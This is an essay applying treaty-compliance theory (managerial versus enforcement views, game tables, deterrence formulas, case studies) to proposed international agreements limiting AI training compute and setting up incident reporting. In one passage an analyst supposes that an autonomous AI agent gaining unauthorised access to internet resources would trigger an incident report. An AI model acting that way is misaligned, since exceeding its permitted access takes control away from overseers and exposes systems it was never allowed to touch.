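# Managerial and enforcement theories of treaty compliance, applied to agreements on AI

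## What treaty compliance means and what an AI agreement would ask

International lawyers and political scientists who study treaty compliance ask why states keep the agreements they sign, why they sometimes break them, and what other states can do about a breach. Much of their disagreement is about whether states that break treaties choose to do so. On the managerial view, most breaches come from unclear rules, weak administration or delay, and the remedy is openness, help and a way to settle disputes. On the enforcement view, a demanding treaty holds only if violators lose more from a breach than they gain. On a third view, internalisation, states obey rules that have become part of their own law, offices and habits.

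Why states breach treaties matters for AI because researchers have begun to draft agreements that would limit, or set conditions on, the development of the most capable systems. The consequences of designing such an agreement for the wrong kind of breach would be serious. Drafters who assume that breaches are mistakes will focus on clear definitions and technical help, while those who expect cheating will want inspectors and penalties first.

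### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what a treaty requires, whatever the reason for it. A country with no AI industry would comply with a ban on very large training runs without changing anything it does. Effectiveness is how far a treaty changes conduct or reduces the problem it addresses, and a treaty can have high compliance but almost no effect. *On Compliance* (1993), in which the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial view, gives the example of whaling. The parties to the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

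The Chayeses still think compliance is worth studying, because treaties ordinarily aim at conduct that the parties expect to ease the problem. They therefore call compliance a "fair first approximation" of effectiveness, though states can comply with a treaty that fails to solve its problem, as happened with whaling.

For AI the approximation could fail in much the same way. Many proposals rest on a compute cap, a limit on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft built around such a cap. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues point out that algorithms and training data keep improving, so the same amount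 of computation produces a more capable model each year. The parties could all stay under the cap while their models grew more dangerous. The draft therefore also restricts some research and lets the parties change the thresholds later. The power to change thresholds helps only if the parties are willing to use it, and the whaling commission had a similar power over its own quotas.

A state can also fall short of its commitment and still do more than a state that complies. One that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 40 per cent has broken its promise, but it has done more than a state that promised to carry on as before and did so. A compliance rate does not measure a treaty's depth of cooperation, which is how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

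### Breach and withdrawal

A state can also stop performing a treaty without breaking it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules for treaties, allows a party to leave in the way the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause in December 2001, when it gave six months' notice that it would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. Its obligations ended in June 2002, and deploying prohibited defences before then would have been a breach.

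So a treaty can collapse even if every party has complied with it. Withdrawal, unlike breach, is always deliberate, which matters to the dispute between the managerial and enforcement theories. It is also public, which gives the remaining parties some time to react. That time may not help much with AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A notice period like the missile treaty's would last about as long as the entire US lead.

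### Two kinds of game

Whether a breach is likely to be deliberate depends partly on what the violator stands to gain, which game theorists show in payoff tables. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

Suppose first that two rivals agree to a compute cap.

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds it |
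|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A exceeds it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps to the cap, A gets 3 by keeping to it too and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by keeping to the cap and 2 by cheating. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game. In such a game, all gain from cooperation, but each gains more by cheating while the others cooperate.

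Now suppose that the same two states want to warn each other of AI accidents and need a common scale of severity.

| | B uses scale X | B uses scale Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses scale X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses scale Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both governments use scale X, neither gains by switching, which makes this a coordination game. A government that sends its warning on the wrong scale has almost certainly made a mistake, and the sensible response is to call and ask. In the first game, assuming a mistake could be harmful, because the breach might be deliberate.

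Both tables treat a state as a single calculating actor. Chayes and Chayes accept that this premise may be useful in game theory, but they doubt that it helps much with improving compliance, and they describe American treaty positions as the outcome of long bargaining among departments, military chiefs and intelligence officials. The first table also assumes a payoff of 4 for racing ahead while the other side holds back. A government convinced that the winner of the race would lose control of its own system would choose a lower number. If that number is below 3, a state does better by keeping to the cap when its partner does, and the game becomes one of coordination. Part of the disagreement over AI agreements is therefore about which table applies.

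### Henkin's claim and its opposite

The usual answer to how often states keep their treaties comes from the American international lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes are sympathetic to this claim, but they note that people repeat it without evidence and that it's hard to see how anyone could supply any. Their example is Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but not other neighbours, such as Turkey and Jordan. It is unclear how to weigh the borders it respected against the two it did not. If every day of peace on every border counts as an act of compliance, nearly any state will score close to 100 per cent, and invasions will barely lower the score.

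Chayes and Chayes find the opposite claim, that a state keeps its word only while doing so serves its interests, just as untestable. Realists, who explain state conduct by power and interest, hold this view, which Chayes and Chayes trace to Machiavelli. Modern realists add that a state also has an interest in its reputation and in the other parties' continued performance. If those interests count, an observer can find some interest behind any promise that a state kept, so no observation counts against the theory.

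The Chayeses conclude that each claim, in its general form, is a background assumption that a scholar should choose for its usefulness. They assumed a general propensity to comply because they wanted to improve compliance. They argue that the realist assumption leads straight to military or economic sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and that it draws attention away from the other methods that secure most compliance in practice.

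This is candid, but an assumption that works well for most treaties may work badly for one in which a single undetected breach could decide the outcome. Which assumption is useful for treaties of that kind depends on which is closer to the truth about them. Evidence can still help answer narrower questions, such as whether a particular breach was deliberate, or whether the states that joined a treaty behaved differently from similar states that stayed out.

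### The duties an AI agreement might contain

Treaties bind states, and a company ordinarily comes under a treaty's rules only once its government has turned them into national law. Because companies train most of the leading AI models, much of an AI agreement would have to work through states regulating those companies.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China, which would form its executive council, and then take in as many other states as possible. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer chip) would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have exceeded the limit. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000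 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would look for existing chips using compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

Reporting incidents is a more modest duty, but it too depends on companies. Paul Triolo, a China and technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold above which they notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

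Licensing companies is another possibility. Scher and colleagues mention it as an alternative to their own plan but think it insufficient, because regulators do not know how to make advanced AI safe either. Their approval procedure for medium-sized training runs still works much like a licence granted for one run at a time.

| Duty | What the state itself would have to do | What companies would have to do under its law |
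|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Keep government laboratories under the cap; enact and apply the limit | Train nothing above it |
| Chip declarations | Declare government chips and the national total | Report the chips they make, sell or hold |
| Inspections | Admit inspectors and guarantee access | Open their data centres |
| Incident reports | Notify other governments of serious incidents | Report incidents to their own government |
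| Licensing | Run a licensing office and refuse unfit applicants | Obtain a licence before training |

A government that turns inspectors away at the border has clearly chosen to do so. The cases in the right-hand column are less clear. A company might exceed the cap while its government was honestly trying to stop it. International law does not ordinarily treat a private company's act as an act of the state, though the state is responsible for its own failure to do what it promised about the company. Whether the state chose the breach then depends on what the company intended and on what the government knew and allowed.

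### AI diplomacy in December 2026

No treaty with duties like these binds the United States and China. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is legally binding in form, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no compute cap, and Article 3 excludes national defence, exempts activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its signatories are companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and they "will aim" to have a committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The American and Chinese governments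 also announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th, but it is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

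The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Donald Trump said afterwards that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", but, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted, he gave no details of their content, timing or application. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included that promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation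 is enough. Without those definitions, neither side could show that the other had broken the promise.

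## The managerial view that most breaches are not deliberate

Chayes and Chayes think that few treaty violations are a "willful flouting of legal obligation" and that most trouble with treaties begins in more ordinary ways. For example, when a promise is left undefined, like the one on human control of military AI, one government can accuse another of bad faith even though both mean to keep it.

They set out this theory in their 1993 article and developed it in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They accept that deliberate breaches happen. Circumstances can change so much after signing that a government decides to break its word, and some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience at home or abroad, with little intention of complying. The theory is that such cases are rare, but the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of general familiarity with foreign affairs and a survey by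 the political scientist Robert Keohane, who went through two hundred years of American foreign relations. He found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question whether to honour it. The small number could mean that American governments felt bound by their promises, or that they seldom made promises they would later want to break.

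### Why governments would tend to comply

Chayes and Chayes give three reasons for presuming that states tend to comply. One is that governments have limited time and staff for analysis, so they don't keep reassessing whether each treaty still serves their interests. Large organisations also run on rules, so officials follow the existing one unless something important has changed. An official who dislikes a treaty will therefore usually argue about what its words mean, because colleagues will listen to that argument but would be much harder to persuade to violate the treaty openly.

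Another reason is that negotiation shapes what states take their interests to be. No state has to join a treaty that harms it. Talks often last for years, and in that time officials learn more about the problem and sometimes revise their view of what their country needs. Before the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department had to clear the American position with nine other bodies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce. Officials who draft a treaty may also have to run it later. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec wrote that early meetings under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on world trade, were like reunions of its drafters, who would have found it personally embarrassing to break their own rules.

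On the managerial view, if many parties keep breaking a treaty, the negotiators probably misjudged the interests of the states that would be bound by it. Similarly, in *What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance*, a Virginia Tech study, environmental treaty practitioners overwhelmingly linked non-compliance to too little consultation among a country's own ministries, particularly during the negotiations. But careful negotiation does not settle a country's interests permanently. Governments spent more than ten years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and then a new American administration found the result unacceptable.

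The last reason is a sense of obligation. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded with a defence of its own or some other military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have caused outrage and put cooperation of every kind at risk for years. They also point to the effort governments put into negotiating treaties, which would make little sense if nobody expected the result to constrain anyone. A realist could answer that the missile example only shows how the wronged state would react, which a purely calculating government would also take into account.

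### Causes that work as defences

Chayes and Chayes name three causes for the many cases in which states seem not to comply: ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity to carry out what the treaty requires, and the time that social and economic change takes. As lawyers, they prefer to call these "defences". Like a defendant who admits to an act but argues that something excuses or justifies it, a government accused of a breach may reply that the text allows its conduct, that it lacks the means to do better, or that it needs more time. If the defence succeeds, there was strictly speaking no violation.

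Governments usually make such pleas in diplomatic meetings rather than before international tribunals, and the other parties decide whether to accept them. The Chayeses add that a plea counts only if the state is acting in good faith. That condition is important because a government that is cheating can offer the same excuses as one that has made a mistake.

### Ambiguity

Drafters can't foresee every case a rule will apply to. They also leave some points vague on purpose, because the two sides may agree only to wording that each can read in its own way. Bell (1997), in *Developing a Culture of Compliance in the International Environmental Regime*, adds that negotiators sometimes keep duties ambiguous to attract as many members as possible. International courts can settle a dispute over meaning only if the states involved consent, so two governments may hold different but reasonable readings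 for years.

For example, GATT prohibited its members from putting quotas on imports. When Japanese steel was hurting American producers, the Nixon administration could not resist the pressure to act, and its trade lawyers devised a "voluntary restraint agreement" in which private Japanese companies promised to limit their sales in the United States. The United States imposed no official quota, though the companies may well have expected one if they refused. Because the rule bound governments and the limit formally came from companies, it was open to argument whether the United States had broken GATT.

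This is a good example of ambiguity but a poor one of an innocent breach, because the American lawyers understood the rule and looked for a way to get much the same result without a quota. Chayes and Chayes say this is the more usual way for a state to operate in a treaty's grey areas, following the letter and leaving others to argue about the spirit. They believe that states often put forward rival readings in good faith, but concede that good faith and evasion are often mixed. So ambiguity covers both honest misunderstanding and calculated avoidance, and clearer drafting would remove the misunderstanding more easily than the avoidance.

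A state can interpret a treaty conscientiously and still fail to convince the other side. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as traditionally read, prohibited testing their components. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. It usually approved a test because the device had too little power, or some other design limit, to work as a real component. The unit applied its rules carefully, but they were secret, and an outside observer could not necessarily see the design limits. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

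More detailed drafting also has drawbacks. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty filled two or three pages, whereas START, a later treaty reducing American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, was as thick as a telephone book. A long list of prohibited items makes it easier to argue that anything not listed is legal. Canfil, of Carnegie Mellon University, argues that attempts to minimise ambiguity can make law harder to apply to new technologies. He distinguishes flexible wording that leads readers towards agreement from flexible wording that leads them to contest the rule. Drafters who took his advice would keep some flexibility, but they would have to know in advance which kind they were writing.

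### Incapacity

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states conduct such tests, and even a poor or badly run state can refrain from them. A party that tested a bomb in the atmosphere could therefore hardly claim that it had lacked the means to comply.

Chayes and Chayes contrast this with a duty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent. The treaty places the duty on the state, but most of the pollution comes from power stations, vehicles and factories. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them, which takes scientific knowledge, competent officials and money. It may do all this and still miss the target because the regulations worked less well than its experts expected. The Chayeses think it is fair to hold a government responsible if it never passes the law, but they are more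 forgiving when the law exists and fails to produce the result.

Many agreements contain both sorts of duty, and one with a compute cap would too. Controlling private firms is difficult even for rich countries. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among other countries, even though both had export controls and presumably wanted to apply them.

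Bell observes that some governments that struggle to put environmental law into practice have the same difficulty with their labour laws, tax laws and building codes. This is useful evidence about intent, because a state that cannot enforce its own building code is probably not singling out its treaty partners when it also fails to enforce an environmental treaty. But Bell thinks some countries probably do take on obligations as window dressing, and an outsider may find it hard to tell them from countries that are unable to comply.

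The best-known example of incapacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required each party to report its consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and aerosols. Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully met this requirement. The parties set up a group of experts, who found that the great majority of the states that had not reported were developing countries, most of which could not collect the data without technical help. Chayes and Chayes say the parties and the treaty's secretariat then worked hard to improve reporting, with some success.

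On the managerial view, the fact that half the members were breaking the reporting rule was a reason to send help, and this seems to have been sensible. Filing a report costs little once a country has the data, and a country has no obvious commercial reason to withhold it. The case is much weaker evidence about duties that are expensive to fulfil. Bell also warns against treating the Montreal Protocol as a general model. A fairly small number of manufacturers made the chemicals, and the large companies that had developed substitutes had a commercial reason to watch for violations, because they wanted to stop others from selling the old products. Few other environmental treaties could count on this kind of help.

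### Delay

Some treaties require changes that no government could make immediately after signing, so an observer who checks too early will find a lot of non-compliance, most of it temporary. Drafters often allow for this in the text. START gave the two sides seven years to make their reductions, in three phases. The Montreal Protocol gave certain developing countries an extra ten years, and Bell reported in 1997, two years before that period ended, that many of them had made substantial progress.

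Drafters can also begin with a framework convention that requires very little, then add duties in later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention required its members only to cooperate on research and related policies, according to their means. As scientists came to agree that CFCs were destroying ozone, the parties negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve consumption, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000. Europe's air pollution treaties developed more slowly. A general agreement to cooperate in 1979 led to a protocol on sulphur in 1985 and another on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

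Chayes and Chayes see human rights treaties as the extreme case of delayed compliance, because the gap between promise and performance may last for decades. They argue that these treaties still start a process of change, and that they gave legitimacy to the movements that brought down authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe in the 1980s. Counting a gap of decades as delay makes the idea very broad. Unless there is a fixed timetable to show when a state has fallen behind, the other parties may wait a long time for a government that never meant to change.

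### How much compliance is enough

Since some non-compliance is normal, Chayes and Chayes think a treaty needs only an "acceptable level" of compliance, enough to protect the interests that led states to sign it. They compare this to a speed limit. When they wrote, the average driver on American interstate highways went perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police were unlikely to stop anyone in that range. The authorities wanted to keep speeding within bounds, and most communities seemed comfortable with the outcome.

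An economist would set the level of compliance by spending more on enforcement until an extra dollar produced only a dollar's worth of extra compliance. The Chayeses consider this correct but useless in practice, because no one can put figures on the costs and benefits. The parties have to settle the level politically, with much the same interests at work as when they negotiated the treaty.

They also think that scholars exaggerate the danger of free riders, who enjoy a treaty's benefits without doing their share. Any members that gain more from the common effort than they put into it will continue even when others drop out. But there may be a tipping point at which so many defect, or one important state defects so badly, that the rest give up. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Any member could legally exempt itself, but the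 ban would have had little effect if Japan, a major importer, had done so. Japan accepted the ban after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other parties suggested that they would refuse its offer to host their next meeting.

Chayes and Chayes expect the acceptable level of compliance to be higher when states rely heavily on one another's performance and would suffer badly from a breach. They concede that treaties on national security should therefore demand strict compliance, and find that to some extent these treaties do. In the 1970s the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan, both parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, until they ended programmes to build plants that could have extracted plutonium. But the United States also stayed in its arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while publishing long lists of alleged Soviet violations for years. It could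 tolerate the alleged violations because none of them threatened the central bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. This tolerance depended on each violation being small compared with what the treaty protected, and violations of an agreement on AI might not be.

### The managerial remedies

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, sums up the managerial strategy as capacity building, rule interpretation and transparency, in contrast to the monitoring and sanctions that enforcement theorists favour. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity in the rules, while money and technical advice deal with states' lack of capacity. Openness about what each state is doing helps bring national policies into line over time. Voigt and Foster (2024), in *Non-Compliance Mechanisms or International Courts*, note that many treaties have set up "in-house" mechanisms for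 this work in recent years.

Sometimes the best way to improve compliance is to change the rule. From 1954, governments tried to reduce oil pollution by limiting how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water. They tightened the limits repeatedly, with only modest results, because no one could easily check what a captain did at sea. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that the oil and water never mixed. The tanks were expensive, but any shipping authority could see whether a tanker had them, and Chayes and Chayes put compliance at close to 100 per cent. Tanker owners presumably had as much reason to save money as before, but they could no longer do so unseen, and discharges from the new ships practically stopped.

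When a state seems to be in breach, the main managerial tool is persistent argument, which Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning". The other parties ask the state to explain itself and examine the explanation. They clarify the rule if the state says it is unclear, and offer help if the state says it lacks money or skill. A government that had made an honest mistake then has what it needs to comply. One that was cheating runs out of excuses and must either obey or break the rule openly, which the Chayeses consider very uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

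In *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes also argue that transparency deters states from breaking a treaty, even if nobody has arranged a penalty. The compute-cap game from the previous section can illustrate why. In each round, a state got 3 if both sides complied, 4 if it alone cheated and 2 if both cheated. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds. A state that never cheats gets 30. If it cheats from the start and its rival finds out after two rounds and abandons the cap, it gets 4 twice and 2 eight times, or 24, so it would have done better to comply. If its rival takes seven rounds to find out, it gets 34, so it gains by cheating. With these numbers, discovery deters cheating if it comes before the halfway point, but only because the rival responds to it. Chayes and Chayes add that states now depend so much on international institutions that sovereignty largely means being a member in good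 standing, a status that a known violator puts at risk.

Their own cases give only limited support to the idea that exposure is enough. Persuasion may have mattered in each case, but each government also faced other pressure. They cite the Soviet Union's eventual agreement to eliminate an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the United States had made progress on future arms agreements depend on it. They also mention that Iraq repeatedly backed down before UN weapons inspectors, but it had just lost a war. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

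Chayes and Chayes don't rule out coercion in "egregious cases", but they think it unsuited to most breaches. Bell compares environmental sanctions to nuclear weapons because they are usually too powerful and controversial to use. A government thinking of imposing them has to weigh one environmental dispute against the rest of its relationship with the other country.

### The Gothenburg test

Researchers can test the three managerial explanations against data from the European air pollution treaties. Under the *Gothenburg Protocol* (1999), which entered into force in 2005, each party accepted national ceilings for 2010 on emissions of sulphur, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia. Norway far exceeded its ceiling for nitrogen oxides, and Kokkvoll Tveit (2018), in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, found little evidence that the managerial explanations could account for this.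 In a companion study, he tested the explanations across the protocol's parties.

To test for ambiguity, he read the text and looked for disagreements about its meaning. He found the language clear and no sign of a dispute, as one would expect with ceilings set in tonnes. To test capacity, he ran regressions to see whether states with higher income per person and better World Bank governance scores complied more. He measured compliance both by whether a state met its ceiling and by its distance from the ceiling. Greater capacity did not improve compliance. For delay, he judged that the parties had had enough time, and he compared the energy use that modellers had projected in 1999 with actual use. Unexpected developments explained only a small part of the non-compliance.

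He then extended the test of capacity in *Does capacity increase compliance?* (2020), which covers 176 emissions targets that 31 states had accepted under five protocols. It accounts for the size of the cut each target required. Capacity had a negative effect. One step up the World Bank's scale of government effectiveness, roughly the difference between Portugal and Finland, was associated with a result about 11 percentage points worse relative to the target.

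Norway's experience suggests one reason, which is that a capable state is better at cutting pollution if it wants to, but also better at producing oil. A 1999 study put the cost of meeting Norway's nitrogen oxide target at 200–300 million kroner a year, and experts warned repeatedly that the country would miss the target. Officials proposed a tax on the emissions several times, but ministers did not adopt one until 2007. Meanwhile the government used its skilled officials and tax system to expand oil and gas production, which raised emissions. Harald Rensvik, the top civil servant in the environment ministry from 1996 to 2011, said that economic interests with high-level political support had kept blocking action.

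The regressions include no measure of how much each government wanted to comply, which the Norwegian case suggests is decisive. States also chose whether to join and helped to set their own targets, so the figures cannot establish that capacity caused the poor results. And the results come from a sample in which nearly all the states were European, with middling or high capacity by world standards.

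A managerialist can reply that a treaty made of numerical ceilings was unlikely to reveal much ambiguity, and that a sample of mostly capable states is a poor guide to the developing countries that failed to report under the Montreal Protocol. There was also less non-compliance than it might seem. Every party met its sulphur ceiling, and PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, had expected before the deadline that the parties would meet most of their ceilings and have the most difficulty with nitrogen oxides. PBL added that many had already gone below their ceilings for other reasons, such as joining the EU, so these successes are weak evidence of a propensity to comply. Some states that failed had still made most of the cut. Germany's nitrogen oxide emissions fell from 83 per cent above its 2010 ceiling in 1999 to 23 per cent above it in 2010.

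Norway's conduct does not fit the enforcement view well either. Its tax came too late for the deadline, but it was costly, and Kokkvoll Tveit cannot explain it by narrow self-interest. He suggests that ministers weighed costs and benefits while the deadline was far off, and felt more bound by the promise as the date approached. The sense of obligation that the Chayeses describe may therefore have played some part. But it does not excuse Norway's conduct before 2007, when the government knew what the target required, had the means to meet it, and gave priority to oil.

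## The enforcement view that compliance is high because treaties ask little

Norway missed a pollution target that was expensive to meet, while many parties to the same protocol met targets they had already reached for other reasons. Enforcement theorists see this pattern as typical of treaties. They argue that states keep most of their promises because most are easy, and that keeping easy promises is weak evidence of how states would treat difficult ones.

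Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, set out this argument in reply to the managerial school. They accept most of its factual claims, including that compliance is generally good and that states have achieved it with little attention to enforcement. But they reject the conclusion that more ambitious treaties could also do without penalties. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect members to violate. A high compliance rate may therefore be a selection effect.

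### Counting mistakes

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. She can't tell what the cuts did unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

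Counting breaches of treaties that have no penalties raises the same problem. A low count could mean that states will keep any treaty even without a threat of punishment, or that without such a threat they sign only treaties that are easy to keep.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation. Ideally, depth would be the share of the possible benefits of cooperation that the treaty secures. Since no one can observe a perfect treaty, they instead use how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a tariff treaty, depth is the gap between the tariff it allows and the tariff that governments would otherwise have charged. The second tariff is always an estimate, which can be the tariff on the day of signing or a projection from the trend of earlier years. They admit that both methods are crude.

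The choice of baseline would matter a great deal for a compute cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than developers used for some models in 2025, so the cap would be deep even when measured against the position at signing. It would be deeper still against the trend, because the computation used for leading models has been growing.

The critique changed how scholars study treaties. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, describes calls for international relations researchers to leave the study of compliance to lawyers and measure conduct more directly. She considers this an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour.

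### How large a penalty has to be

Downs and colleagues argue that to deter cheating in a mixed-motive game, a penalty must make the violator lose at least as much as it gains from the violation. Nothing else about the penalty's size matters for deterrence, and it need not match the breach in kind or equal the harm to the victim. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that a penalty large enough to compensate the victim may be too small to deter, because the violator can gain more than the victim loses.

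Suppose that a state gains G in the one period when it cheats and the others have not yet reacted. They then withdraw their cooperation for T periods, and in each of these the state is worse off by L than if the treaty had continued. Governments care less about later losses than about immediate ones, so a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, converts each loss to its present value. A loss of L in the next period counts as Ld today, the same loss a period later counts as Ld², and so on. Cheating does not pay if

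G ≤ L(d + d² + ... + dᵀ)

Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent. The right-hand side then takes these values:

| Periods of punishment | Largest gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95L |
| 2 | 1.85L |
| 5 | 4.30L |
| 10 | 7.62L |
| 20 | 12.19L |
| Endless | 19L |

In the compute-cap game, a state that cheated got 4 instead of 3, so its gain G was 1. Mutual cheating then gave it 2 instead of 3, so its loss L in each period of punishment was also 1. One period of punishment would not quite deter cheating, but two would.

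Each added period of punishment deters less than the one before, because governments discount the distant future heavily. Even endless punishment imposes a total discounted loss of only d/(1 − d) times L, or 19L here. If the gain is larger than that, the other parties cannot deter the breach however long they withdraw cooperation, and would need another penalty to raise L. A less patient government is harder to deter. With a discount factor of 0.8, endless punishment amounts to only 4L. The formula also assumes that the others discover the breach after one period, and slower detection would let the violator collect G more than once.

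### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues apply this reasoning to two states that each charge a 100 per cent tariff when they have no treaty. Each would like to protect its own industries whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cut their tariffs. If one breaks the treaty, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods.

In this model, the two states must threaten two periods of punishment to sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even if each state threatens to abandon the treaty permanently, the largest cut they can sustain is 37.19 per cent. Tariffs would therefore stay at about 63 per cent, although both governments would gain from lower ones.

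The limit arises because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. A government that charges its preferred tariff gives up very little by lowering it slightly, so it has little to gain by secretly raising it again. The sacrifice grows faster than the size of the cut. Under the approximation in the paper's appendix, doubling a small cut roughly doubles the treaty's value to each side but quadruples the gain from cheating.

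The 37.19 per cent figure depends on invented preferences, so it has no significance outside the model. The general result, that deeper agreements need larger penalties, holds only for mixed-motive games. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument fails if such games are much rarer in important fields than game theorists suppose. They add that this is hard to check because a government's true preferences are hard to observe.

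### Shallow treaties on arms and ozone

Downs points out that states seldom have to carry out a threat that works, so sanctions would be rare whether enforcement was irrelevant or highly effective. Counting the disputes that governments settle informally doesn't show whether enforcement matters either, because they may settle for fear of a formal ruling, much as a defendant accepts a plea bargain to avoid a trial.

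Downs and colleagues therefore looked at what the treaties required. If penalties were irrelevant, many treaties without enforcement provisions should have sharply changed what states were doing. They found few that had. Their main examples from arms control come from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both sides could add missiles on submarines and keep improving their weapons.

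SALT II, which followed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers and bombers. But it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons, including the permitted cruise missiles, could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted a "remarkable compatibility" between the limits and the programmes both sides had planned. Such limits are easy to keep, though they can still be useful because each government learns that the other will not exceed its plans.

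The depth of the Montreal Protocol is harder to judge. Halving CFC consumption was a large change from the level at signing, but Downs and colleagues call the protocol shallow. They cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that polluters were already prepared to make the reductions it required, and they add that most of the cuts came before ratification. This timing is weak evidence, because companies that expect a treaty may change their products before it takes effect, in which case the treaty caused the early cuts too.

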